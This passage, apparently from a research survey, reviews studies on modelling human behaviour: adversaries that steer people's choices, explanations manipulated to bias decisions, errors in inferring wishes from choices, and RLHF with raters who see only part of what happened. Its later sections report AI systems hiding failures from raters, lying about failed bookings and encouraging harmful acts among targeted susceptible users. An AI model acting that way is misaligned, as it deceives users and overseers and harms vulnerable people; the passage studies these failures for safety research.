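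The last task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a human investor received 20 units and sent some of them to a trustee. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the trustee decided how much to send back. Dezfouli and colleagues trained two versions of the adversary to play the trustee, using the same model of human investors for both. They trained one to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first to build trust, then cut its repayments, and returned nothing in the final round. They trained the other to make both players' total earnings equal.

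When playing with people, the selfish trustee earned significantly more than one that repaid at random, and the fair trustee left a significantly smaller gap between the players' earnings. Both did slightly worse with people than with the network, as in the two-option task.

How much of the effect on a model carries over to people varies greatly between settings. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* altered images very slightly to make them look like the wrong category. In one experiment, people chose the answer that the alteration favoured on 52% of trials, while a neural network did so on 85.3%. Chance was 50%, so the alteration moved people by 2 points and the network by about 35. A likely reason for the difference between settings is that Dezfouli and colleagues trained their network on people's behaviour in the same task.

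Even a network trained on the right task can fail when an adversary pushes it into situations that its training data didn't cover, which machine-learning researchers call extrapolation error. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small to limit this error. They also proposed testing the adversary on people, adding the new data to the training set, and repeating until the adversary works. They conjectured that this would often succeed but did not try it.

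### Explanations chosen to change decisions

The experiments described so far steered people with rewards and the order of events. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) used the explanation that accompanies an AI system's recommendation, which is closer to ordinary AI influence.

Their participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased or whether a text was toxic. For each case, they saw the AI's prediction and a score for how much each feature, such as age or a particular word, had contributed to it. SHAP and LIME, two standard explanation methods, compute such scores from the AI's behaviour.

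Li and Yin trained a small neural network for each task to predict a participant's decision from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. They then adjusted the scores in the explanation until the network predicted the decision they wanted. They left the recommendation unchanged and required the scores to add up to a total that supported it. The adjusted scores started as random numbers and did not draw on the AI system, so they no longer explained its prediction.

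| Task | People in the training data | Accuracy of the behaviour model |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 78 | 74% |
| Reoffending | 80 | 79% |
| Biased text | 72 | 65% |
| Toxic text | 42 | 76% |

These accuracies are modest for a choice between two answers. A rule that people always accept the AI's recommendation might be about as accurate, and it would be useless for choosing an explanation. The accuracies alone therefore don't show that the networks had learned how explanations affect people, but the trials with new participants provide better evidence.

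In the harmful version, Li and Yin tried to make participants' decisions unfair, for example by nudging them to predict that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. They measured the gaps between groups in false positives and false negatives. Compared with standard explanations, the manipulated ones significantly widened the false-positive gap in the income and reoffending tasks and the false-negative gap in the biased-text task. In the toxic-text task, the increase in the false-positive gap was only marginally significant. There were eight comparisons, two in each of four tasks, and three gave clear results. This is good evidence that the method can work, but not that it works reliably.

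The clearest result (p < 0.01) was for biased text, where the behaviour model was least accurate. The tasks differ in other ways too, but this is another reason not to judge how well a model can steer people's choices by its accuracy.

In the helpful version, Li and Yin used the same behaviour models to nudge people towards the answer obtained by statistically combining human and AI judgments. Participants' accuracy improved significantly in three of the four tasks. The exception was the toxic text task, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

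Li and Yin conclude that people generally failed to notice anything wrong with the explanations. Participants rated the manipulated explanations about as useful and transparent as the standard ones. But each participant saw only one kind of explanation, and the survey didn't ask whether anything seemed odd, so similar ratings are weak evidence that nobody noticed. There was also an exception, in that participants shown harmful explanations of toxic text trusted the AI significantly less than those shown LIME explanations.

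### Finding a weakness and exploiting it

Researchers used the same model of investors to produce both a selfish trustee and a fair one, and the same models of decision-makers to make people less fair and to make them more accurate. They changed only the goal they gave the optimiser. A model good enough to reveal a weakness before an AI system's release can therefore also be used to exploit it.

Developers still have strong reason to use such models. Inspecting the rewards in the competition would have revealed no unfairness, because both options gave rewards equally often. The bias appears only when a person, or a model of one, makes the choices. *Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against AI-assisted decisions, argues more generally that robustness tests must account for human factors. A developer could use a behaviour model to search for the explanations or default settings that would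 mislead users most, then check the worst ones in a small, harmless trial.

Keeping the models secret would offer limited protection. RaCaS shows that a capable manipulator can manipulate people without such a model, and building one can be cheap. Li and Yin trained all four of their behaviour models on data from 272 people, who were paid a base rate of $1.20 each, or about $326 in total. A company that runs a popular AI product already has far more data on how users react. Li and Yin therefore ask for better protection of the records of people's interactions with AI, which may be more practical than keeping the models secret.

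The attacker also has an advantage when the model is wrong, because they can try an idea on users, drop it if it fails and try another. A developer who finds no weakness with a wrong model may conclude that the system is safe. If Dezfouli and colleagues had used only the adversary trained on Q-learners, the 58.1% it achieved on the human-trained network would have suggested that people are hard to steer in this task. The adversary trained on that network reached 70% with real people. A failed attack is therefore informative only if attacks designed with the same model are known to work on people in similar situations.

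### From two options to a conversation

These tasks are far simpler than conversations. In the competition, a designer had only four possible moves on each trial (rewarding both options, either one, or neither). Dezfouli and colleagues still used 48,400 human choices to train a network for this task. A chatbot can say almost anything, so training data will cover a much smaller share of what it might say, and extrapolation error is likely to be a much bigger problem.

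The participants also had little reason to resist, because they had no prior preference for the left or right option and a wrong choice cost them a cent at most. Nudges seem to be much weaker outside the laboratory. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the average effect of nudges was 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for publication bias, compared with 1.16 for RaCaS. The experiments also measured choices rather than beliefs, and a person can keep choosing an option without believing it is better.

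Researchers could test a model of persuasion in the same way. They could use the belief network that Moore and colleagues built for the claim about social media to select some arguments that it predicts will change people's beliefs a lot and others that will barely change them, then show each set to new participants. If both sets changed beliefs equally, the network would be a poor guide to which chatbot is more persuasive, however well it had replayed the earlier conversations.

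## Reading people's wishes and ratings through a wrong model of them

In the steering experiments, designers used a model of people to predict their choices. Developers also use such models in reverse, to infer people's wishes from their choices. Recommendation systems learn from clicks in this way, and chatbots from ratings. If the model is wrong, developers misjudge what people want, and an AI system built to serve the inferred wishes may steer people towards things they don't want.

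Suppose a language-learning app offers a user a choice every evening between a quiz, which is fun right away, and a lesson, which pays off weeks later. The lesson is worth 3 units more to her overall, but she looks only one step ahead, so she picks the quiz 90% of the time. A developer who assumes Boltzmann-rational choice with β = 1 will reason that

P(quiz) / P(lesson) = exp(U(quiz) − U(lesson)) = 9

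and conclude that the quiz is worth ln 9, or about 2.2 units, more than the lesson. The estimate is off by 5.2 units and has the wrong sign. More data only makes the developer surer of it. After 100 choices the 95% interval runs from about 1.5 to 2.9, and after 10,000 choices from 2.13 to 2.26.

A developer who knew that she looks only one step ahead would interpret the 2.2 units as how much more she enjoys the quiz this evening, and would not treat her choices as evidence about the weeks after.

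### How accurate the model has to be

Researchers call the inference of wishes from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning. They write the wishes as a reward function with unknown parameters θ and look for the θ that makes the observed behaviour most probable under their model of the person. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate that model has to be. They measured its error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

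KL(person ‖ model) = Σ p(a) × ln[p(a) / q(a)], with the sum running over all actions a

Here p(a) is how often the person takes action a, and q(a) is how often the model predicts it. The divergence is zero if the two are equal for every action. If the model had predicted that the language learner picks the quiz 85% of the time, the divergence would be about 0.01. A Boltzmann model that contains her true wishes predicts 4.7%, which gives a divergence of 2.4.

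Their Theorem 2 gives a discouraging result for decisions with a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any assumed model, any set of recorded actions and any small number ε, there is a possible person whose wishes are far from the inferred ones, even though their behaviour differs from the model by less than ε in every situation and their most likely actions are exactly the recorded ones. The theorem states that the squared error is more than half of the largest squared distance between any two possible values of θ. That fraction should be a quarter, because if the inferred value lies in the middle of the range, the true value can be at most half the range away, but the error is still large.

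In the paper's illustration, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ sets whether she likes low numbers or high ones. She follows the Boltzmann rule, except that if she strongly prefers low numbers, she gives a tiny strip of numbers next to 1 a billion times its proper weight. A developer who sees her pick from that strip wrongly concludes that she likes high numbers. With a strip 10⁻¹² wide, the KL divergence is only about 0.01. But she picks from that strip only about six times in 10,000, so a developer with a decent sample of her choices would hardly ever make this mistake.

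Theorem 3 concerns the average over possible samples, and is much more hopeful:

E[‖θ̃ − θ\*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(person ‖ model with wishes θ\*)]

where θ\* stands for the true wishes and θ̃ for the inferred ones, and the average on the right runs over the situations the person encounters. The expected squared error is at most 2/c times the error in the model, so a better model guarantees a tighter limit on the mistake.

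The theorem assumes strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, must bend downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. So an action that loses appeal as some reward rises must not regain it as the reward rises further. For example, somebody who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate got better. There are natural exceptions, such as a small maze given by Hong and colleagues in which going up is the best move if the reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

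With unlimited data the bound has a short proof. The inferred wishes θ̃ make the observed actions as probable as the model allows. Because the curve bends at a rate of at least c, the average log-probability at θ\* must be lower by at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ\*‖². That drop also equals

KL(person ‖ model with wishes θ\*) − KL(person ‖ model with wishes θ̃)

which cannot exceed its first term. Hong and colleagues assume log-concavity for both the person and the model, but this argument needs it only for the model, where a developer can check it.

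A developer can measure only the second of these divergences, which is how badly the fitted model predicts behaviour. For the language learner it is zero, because a model that assigns the quiz a value 2.2 units higher predicts her 90% exactly. The divergence in the theorem is 2.4, and nobody can calculate it without already knowing what she wants. A model can therefore predict a person's behaviour perfectly and still be entirely wrong about their wishes.

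The factor 2/c can also be very large. Suppose one option is worth 6.9 units more to a user than another, so the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 predicts that she picks it 99.9% of the time. Because she sometimes presses the wrong button, she picks the better option only 99% of the time. The model error is a KL divergence of only 0.014, but the developer infers a difference of 4.6 units instead of 6.9. For choices this lopsided, c is about 0.001 and 2/c is about 2,000.

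Other theoretical results are less encouraging. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far a person may depart from each of the standard models before the inference fails. In a follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they concluded that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that a model of perfectly optimal people tolerates no misspecification, while the Boltzmann model tolerates several forms. These results conflict less with those of Hong and colleagues than they appear to, because Hong and colleagues' bound allows huge errors when c is small.

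Hong and colleagues also ran experiments in grid mazes, where simulated people could head for a distant goal past pools of lava or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1 unit. Some of these people underestimated how often they would slip (the true rate was 30%), and others cared too little about the future. The researchers inferred the goal's value as if each person were noisily optimal. The error in that value grew with the KL divergence, but less than proportionally, and small divergences went with small errors. They found the same in Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a pad, when they inferred the pad's location from the flight path.

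Ten people then played a version of the game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, and shifted the assumed model in steps from near-optimal play towards the imitation. The inferred location became more accurate as the model got closer to the imitation. That is encouraging, but a developer who doesn't know the right answer can't move the model straight towards it, as this procedure does. Real improvements to a model may correct one bias and leave another, or add a bias that the person doesn't have.

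### The wrong bias and the wrong options

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, examined what happens when the assumed bias is of the wrong kind. They used simulated people, because nobody can order a volunteer to have one particular bias, or know for certain what a volunteer wants. A rational planner in their simulations values each situation s by the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

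Here s′ is the next situation, r the immediate reward and γ the weight on the future. The researchers created eight kinds of irrational planner, each by changing one part of the equation. Short-sighted planners have a lower γ or stop calculating after a few steps. A planner with an illusion of control exaggerates the probabilities of the most likely outcomes in P, and a Boltzmann-rational planner replaces the maximum with a noisy choice.

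The researchers then generated 20 random decision problems and tried to infer from a planner's behaviour which of 64 reward functions it had. Their inferences were far worse when they assumed a Boltzmann-rational planner but the planner had another bias than when they modelled the bias correctly. The wrong assumption could even give worse results than ignoring the behaviour altogether.

A developer can end up further from the truth by observing the language learner's choices than by ignoring them. Suppose the developer starts out thinking it equally likely that the quiz is worth 2.2 units more than the lesson or 2.2 units less. Each time she picks the quiz, the odds that it is worth more are multiplied by 9, and each time she picks the lesson, they are divided by 9. After ten evenings, with nine quizzes and one lesson, the developer has odds of 43 million to 1 that the quiz is worth more,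 which is wrong. A developer who ignored her choices would still have even odds.

When the researchers modelled the bias correctly, irrational behaviour was often more informative than rational behaviour. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever she cared about, so her behaviour revealed only 0.004 of the 1.39 units of information needed to tell the four apart. A driver who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, so her behaviour revealed 0.70 units.

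The assumed model didn't have to be exact, either. In many of the simulations, assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still gave much better results than assuming Boltzmann rationality, as did mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another. A developer who suspects that users are short-sighted may well gain from even a crude model of their short-sightedness.

A model of a person also has to include the options she chose from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheaper, larger pack beside it. Her choice is no evidence that she prefers it to the other pack, but an observer who assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Similarly, if a chatbot user takes the first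 of five suggestions without reading the rest, a developer could wrongly conclude that she preferred it to the others.

Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes in four grid mazes, with 24 combinations of maze and option sets for each type of mistake. They measured regret, the reward a robot loses by inferring wishes from the assumed options instead of the real ones, so negative regret means the mistake helped.

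| Where the best option is | Assumed options compared with the real ones | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| In both sets | Too few | 0.04 |
| In both sets | Too many | −0.04 |
| In both sets | Some missing, some added | −0.001 |
| Only in the assumed set | Too many | 0.228 |
| Only in the assumed set | Some missing, some added | 2.059 |

The top two figures mirror each other because swapping the real and assumed sets turns one mistake into the other, and the person makes the same choice in both. The large figure at the bottom, which has a standard error of about 1.3, depends on a few disasters, the worst with a regret of 24.7. The median regret was zero in every row.

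The disasters occur when the person's choice is the worst of the options the robot assumes they had. In one example, the simulated person had only two routes, both long and full of lava, and took the slightly better one. The robot assumed she had chosen between that route and several shorter ones with less lava, so it inferred that she wanted a long walk through lava, the opposite of what she wanted.

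Freedman and colleagues suggest erring on the side of assuming too many options, since this makes the worst case less likely. That is sensible for a robot facing unknown risks, but it can still lead to regret. The peanut shopper's observer assumes too many options, and when the best option is one that the person never considered, the average regret is still 0.228.

### What behaviour alone cannot settle

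One might hope to learn a person's biases from her behaviour along with her wishes. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that this is impossible without further assumptions. The language learner's choices fit at least four accounts of her:

- She is Boltzmann-rational, and the quiz is worth 2.2 units more to her.
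- She looks one step ahead, and the lesson is worth more to her in the long run.
- She tends to pick whatever is worse for her (β = −1), and the lesson is worth 2.2 units more.
- She wants neither, and has a habit of pressing the quiz button nine times in ten.

All four accounts predict the same behaviour, so watching her on more evenings won't show which is right. Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation, will tend to reject the account with realistic wishes and realistic biases, because it takes longer to write down. The other three are about as simple as an explanation can be, because they only describe what she does and attribute all of it to a single cause, which is her wishes in one account, perversity in another and habit in the third.

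The argument is sound within its limits, and most researchers respond by adding assumptions. Hong and colleagues report that Rohin Shah and others tried in 2019 to learn people's biases from their behaviour across similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. Simulations by Chan and colleagues suggest that rough prior knowledge can be enough.

Experiments can also supply some of what is missing. The app could ask the language learner to choose now between a quiz and a lesson for an evening next month. If she picks the lesson this time, short-sightedness is a better explanation than a love of quizzes. This assumes that she wants the same things next month as today, which her choices can't prove but few people would dispute. The app could also ask what she wants from the course, and assume that she means what she says.

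People make assumptions like these whenever they guess one another's goals, and some of them are explicit in the food-truck model. The argument shows that data alone can't determine these assumptions, so somebody has to choose them. A developer who adopts the Boltzmann rule by default is also making that choice.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Chatbot developers infer people's wishes more from ratings than from ordinary behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of outputs, and the developer uses the Boltzmann rule to fit a reward model to their comparisons. The developer then trains the AI system to produce outputs that score well on this model. A rater who knows exactly what she wants and reports it honestly can still mislead the developer if she is wrong about what the AI system did.

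Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out the consequences. Let G(s) be the true value of a course of events s, of which the rater sees only an observation o, such as a log file. She compares the values she expects given her beliefs:

P(she prefers o to o′) = σ(β × (E[G | o] − E[G | o′]))

with σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). This is the Boltzmann rule for two options, applied to what she thinks happened. A developer who assumes that she saw everything will, even with unlimited data, recover the value she believes each course of events to have, which Lang and colleagues call G_obs. It differs from the true value by her mistakes:

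G_obs(s) = G(s) + overestimate − underestimate

If training on these ratings produces behaviour that looks better to raters than the best behaviour but is worse, raters must overestimate it more than they do the best behaviour, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a system looks better by making raters overestimate it more, and overjustification when it gives up true value so that raters underestimate it less.

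In one of their examples, an assistant installs software. It has already installed a graphics driver, worth 1 unit, and can now try to install CUDA, Nvidia's package for computing on graphics cards. Success adds 10 units, a visible failure subtracts 5 and a hidden failure subtracts 6. The attempt succeeds half the time. The assistant can add a command that suppresses error messages, so that a failure doesn't appear in the log. When the log contains nothing about CUDA, the rater thinks it equally likely that the assistant hid a failure or never tried.

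| What the assistant does | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and suppresses errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training on the ratings favours suppressing errors, although the rater would object if she knew. Training would favour the honest attempt only if, on seeing a log with no errors, she thought the probability that errors had been suppressed was greater than 5/6.

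A more suspicious rater doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose the attempt succeeds only 10% of the time, and she is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. Stopping after the driver is then the best choice, worth 1 unit, but she values it at −4.4. She correctly values a logged attempt at −2.5. Training therefore favours the attempt, which will probably fail, because she suspects that stopping is a hidden failure.

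Neither result requires the assistant to intend anything. Evidence from real people is consistent with both results. Lang and colleagues cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), in which models trained on human feedback led people with limited time to overestimate the models' performance.

If raters knew exactly how the system behaves and were ideal Bayesians, their mistakes would cancel out on average, much like the errors in the informed user's beliefs about a flattering chatbot. Training would then optimize for true value. But training keeps changing how the system behaves, so raters' understanding of it soon becomes outdated.

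### Correcting ratings with a model of the rater's beliefs

A developer who knew what raters believe after seeing each log could look for the wishes that would lead raters with those beliefs to give the ratings they gave. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four settings of the software examples. Assuming that raters saw everything led to the wrong behaviour in all four settings, while allowing for their beliefs led to the right behaviour in three.

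In the remaining setting, the assistant still suppressed errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the ratings determine only the average value of those two outcomes, weighted by the rater's beliefs. A reward function can therefore fit every rating while putting an enormous value on success with suppressed errors and a correspondingly low value on ordinary success. Lang and colleagues call this freedom in the reward function ambiguity. It was also present in one of the three successful settings, and they attribute that success to luck.

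They prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values when no ambiguity remains. As with 2/c, the size of the effect depends on how clearly the ratings distinguish one set of wishes from another.

These calculations give the rater a probability for every possible course of events, which no real person has. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suppose instead that she thinks in features, such as whether a program works or has a security hole. Write w(f) for how much she values feature f, λ(f) for how far it is really present, and ε(f) for how far she believes it is:

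rating = Σ ε(f) × w(f)

true value = Σ λ(f) × w(f)

The developer solves the first equation for w and substitutes the answer into the second. In an early OpenAI experiment that Lang and Forré describe, raters sometimes approved of a simulated robot hand that seemed to be holding a ball but was only in front of it. If the developer knows the raters believed the hand was holding the ball, their approval is evidence in favor of grasping the ball, not of hovering in front of it.

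Lang and Forré's example of security holes shows that the method requires knowing what the rater noticed and having a rating of a hole she did notice. Suppose a rater values working code at 3 and a hole at −4, and the developer already knows the value of working code. She misses a hole in a working program and rates the program 3. A developer who assumes she saw the hole concludes that holes do no harm, while one who knows she missed it learns nothing about holes from this rating. She then notices a hole in another working program and rates that program −1. The developer who knows what she noticed can now work out that a hole is worth −4 and correct the first program's score from 3 to −1. A developer who assumed she saw both holes would infer values of 0 and −4 and average them to −2.

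So the ratings can still be enough if raters miss some holes, but not if they miss all of them. If raters never noticed a hole, a reward function that treats holes as desirable would fit their ratings as well as the true one. In general, the ratings are enough if the developer can build the feature profile of anything the AI system might do by adding and subtracting the profiles that raters believe they have seen. Background knowledge can replace some ratings. In another of the paper's examples, a developer needs a child's ratings of four stories to learn how she values four features. Three stories are enough if the developer knows that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree.

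No developer has a list of the features that raters think in, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement to know them. By their definition, an assumed model covers the true one if, for every set of wishes the true model allows, it contains a set that implies the same ratings and the same true values. If the ratings also leave no ambiguity about the values within the covering model, then any wishes in it that reproduce the ratings give the correct value for everything the AI system does, and the developer doesn't need to identify the rater's own features.

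The two conditions are hard to satisfy together. A model flexible enough to allow any rating of any behaviour would cover every rater, but we could then learn nothing about the true values from the ratings. A narrower model leaves less ambiguity but is more likely to exclude the real rater. The theorem also requires exact covering, and Lang and Forré leave an approximate version to future work.

They propose building the covering model from a large language model, using its internal activity in place of the list of features. The developer would give the language model only what raters saw, and fit a weighted sum of its internal activity to the ratings. The developer would then run it on the full record and apply the same weights to its activity to get the corrected values. Nobody has yet shown that this works.

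The proposal is most plausible when information is missing from what raters see, because the language model can't fill the gap either. It is much more speculative when a rater has the information and misunderstands it, since the language model has to reproduce the misunderstanding. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it, or using an earlier and less capable version. An earlier version will miss more security holes, but there is little reason to expect it to miss the same ones a tired engineer would.

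A different problem with prompting is that it may change a language model's answers without changing the features, since a model can give a false answer while its internal activity still reflects the true one. Pohl and colleagues' simulated participants also made large errors about individuals, which is discouraging. More hopefully, Lang and Forré point out that Centaur's internal activity helps predict brain activity in people doing the same tasks.

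A developer could test any such model by asking raters what they think happened. For example, a rater could read a silent log and estimate how likely it is that the installation failed, and the developer could compare her estimate with the model's prediction. Lang and colleagues also suggest mixing many cheap ratings based on partial information with a few expensive ones based on the full record. The full-record ratings would show directly where ratings change once people know more. They work best for tasks like installing software, where a rater who sees the whole log can tell what went wrong. A rater who sees all of a long mathematical proof may still be unable to tell whether it is correct.

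## Training an assistant on simulated users

A developer who corrects ratings for what raters missed still needs people to give the ratings. Many developers now train assistants on simulated users instead. They mostly use reinforcement learning, which makes replies that earn more reward more likely. The simulated user writes the user's messages, and its opinion of the assistant's replies may also serve as the reward. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), for example, trained an assistant to maximise the average rating that a simulated user gave its replies.

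Training rewards replies that exploit a flaw in the simulated user, as with the modelled user who believed every citation. A test averages over the replies the assistant already gives, so a flaw that few of them trigger may barely affect the result.

### How training finds a rare flaw

Suppose people would rate an assistant's replies from 0 to 10, with every rating equally likely. One reply in 100 ends with "Does that solve it?" The question doesn't affect people's ratings, so replies average 5 with or without it. The simulated user predicts people's ratings perfectly except when a reply ends with this question. It is so agreeable that it then always answers yes and rates the reply 10.

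As a test, this simulated user is excellent, because it gives the assistant an average of 5.05 when the true figure is 5. Now suppose the developer generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest simulated rating. If any of them ends with the question, such a reply wins, and its real rating is 5 on average. Otherwise the best ordinary reply wins, with an expected rating of 10n/(n + 1). The expected real rating of the winner is therefore

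0.99ⁿ × 10n/(n + 1) + (1 − 0.99ⁿ) × 5

| Replies to choose from | Chance that the winner ends with the question | Simulated rating | Real rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.05 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 10% | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 63% | 10.0 | 6.8 |
| 500 | 99% | 10.0 | 5.0 |

Choosing among a few replies helps people a lot, because the simulated user is nearly always right. With 500 replies to choose from, the benefit to people disappears, even though the simulated rating is almost perfect. Reinforcement learning has much the same effect because it favours high-scoring replies over many rounds, although it doesn't choose from a fixed list. The question in this example is harmless, but if the assistant tended to add it to thin answers, heavy selection would leave people worse off than no selection.

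*LOGIGEN* (2026) found a similar rise and fall. The researchers trained two customer-service agents with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. They set the model's temperature, which controls how much its wording varies, to 0.1 for one agent and 1.0 for the other. The agent with the more predictable customer earned more reward in training. But when GPT-4.1 played the customer, that agent's score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, and the agent trained with the more varied customer eventually overtook it. There was no sign of a decline when DeepSeek played the customer.

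The reward in *LOGIGEN* depends on the state of the company's database, so an agent can't earn it just by pleasing the customer. The researchers suggest that the agent instead learned phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable responses from DeepSeek. A simulated user can therefore distort training even when its opinion isn't the reward. The experiment used only simulated customers, so it doesn't show how either agent would have done with people.

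### Four simulated users, and a test on people

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, did ask people. They trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, that differed only in the simulated user they practised on. The four simulated users all came from the same, larger language model:

- a plain role-player, told to act as a user with a certain goal
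- a role-player whose conversations opened with a real user's first message
- a role-player with a persona, such as someone impatient who wants short answers
- a fine-tuned user, trained on the users' side of about 269,000 real conversations with OpenAI models

Conversations ran to at most five exchanges. Two other language models, which knew the user's goal, scored each conversation to supply the reward.

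In the human test, 283 participants worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. At each turn they saw replies from two assistants side by side and picked one. Suh and colleagues also scored the assistants in conversations with simulated users, including a second fine-tuned user they had kept out of training. They also tested the assistants on WildBench, which has 1,024 tasks from real users and a checklist for judging the reply to each task.

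| Simulated user in training | Score with the plain role-player | Score with the held-out user | WildBench checklist items met | People's preference over the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 68.5 | 61.1 | 51.1% | Not applicable |
| Plain role-player | 88.5 | 73.0 | 53.6% | 50.6% |
| Role-player, real first message | 87.6 | 74.7 | 56.6% | Not tested |
| Role-player with a persona | 87.6 | 76.8 | 57.7% | Not tested |
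| Fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.8 | 61.5% | 58.1% |

In conversations with the plain role-player, all four kinds of training raised the assistant's score by around 20 points. People had no detectable preference for the assistant trained on the plain role-player over the untrained one, and they preferred the assistant trained on the fine-tuned user to both. A developer who both trained and tested the assistant on the plain role-player would have reported a large improvement that people could barely notice, if at all.

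The 95% interval for the 50.6% is 46.5% to 54.9%, so the role-player may have helped slightly and doesn't seem to have done much harm. In this case, the training was mostly wasted because the role-player was a poor model of people.

The fine-tuned user's advantage over the plain role-player is modest (57.3% in the direct comparison) and was measured on English writing tasks with one small assistant. The test on people didn't include the better role-players. They did worse than the fine-tuned user on WildBench, but the fine-tuned user may have had an advantage there because its training data and WildBench use different conversations from the same collection.

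Increasing the size of the fine-tuned user from 14 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the share of WildBench comparisons in which the resulting assistant beat the untrained one from 68.4% to 75.0%. Using newer and larger models as role-players brought no significant gain. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently without becoming more like a real user. The fine-tuned user's advantage over the plain role-player was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points on the checklists, and was not significant in maths or coding. That makes sense, since an assistant needs to know less about its user when there is a correct answer.

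### When the reward is approval

Even a perfectly realistic simulated user would be a dangerous source of reward if people sometimes approve of things that harm them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training Llama-3-8B, a small and initially well-behaved model, to win approval from simulated users.

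In one task, the assistant's booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when told about it, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. In another task, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. They approved of encouragement, so the chatbot learned to give it. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

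The researchers then made the therapy task more realistic by having only some users reward encouragement. Even when only 2% did, the assistant learned to encourage those users and to behave properly with everyone else.

Even 2% of users can have this effect if the assistant can recognise them. Suppose encouragement earns 1 point from a susceptible user and loses 1 point with anyone else. An assistant that encourages everyone loses 0.96 points per user on average, so training suppresses the behaviour. An assistant that encourages only susceptible users gains an average of 0.02 points per user. This gain is tiny, but no other part of the reward offsets it.

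This result depends on several assumptions about the users. A prompted language model decided what they approved of. The background descriptions of the susceptible users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, although the targeting also occurred when the descriptions didn't call them gullible. In a third task, users asked for advice about trying something harmful, and those who went ahead had a good experience. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic. They argue that only a small minority of real users needs to resemble the simulated ones. That is reasonable, but the study can't show how large that minority is or how easily an assistant could recognise it in ordinary conversations.

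The remedies were disappointing. Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy task, although it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, the trained model stopped lying and instead tried to discourage the user from travelling, which is subtler and harder to detect.

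A milder problem has since appeared with real users. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the changes came at once, the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

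El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. They used two training methods and checked for harmful content such as misrepresentation and disinformation. Such content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons. The largest increase was in one model's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%.

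They also tested one of the trained models on people, who preferred its sales pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 choices (56%). The simulated customers had therefore been a useful guide to what real customers like. Misrepresentation in that model's pitches rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%, so it can't explain much of the preference. But the result shows that a realistic audience does not protect against dishonesty, because if real customers like an exaggerated pitch, a simulated customer that predicts them correctly will reward exaggeration.

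Developers therefore face two separate problems. The simulated user may react differently from people, a difference that better data on people can reduce. People's reactions may also be a poor measure of what is good for them, and predicting those reactions more accurately can't fix that.

### The case for doing without models of people

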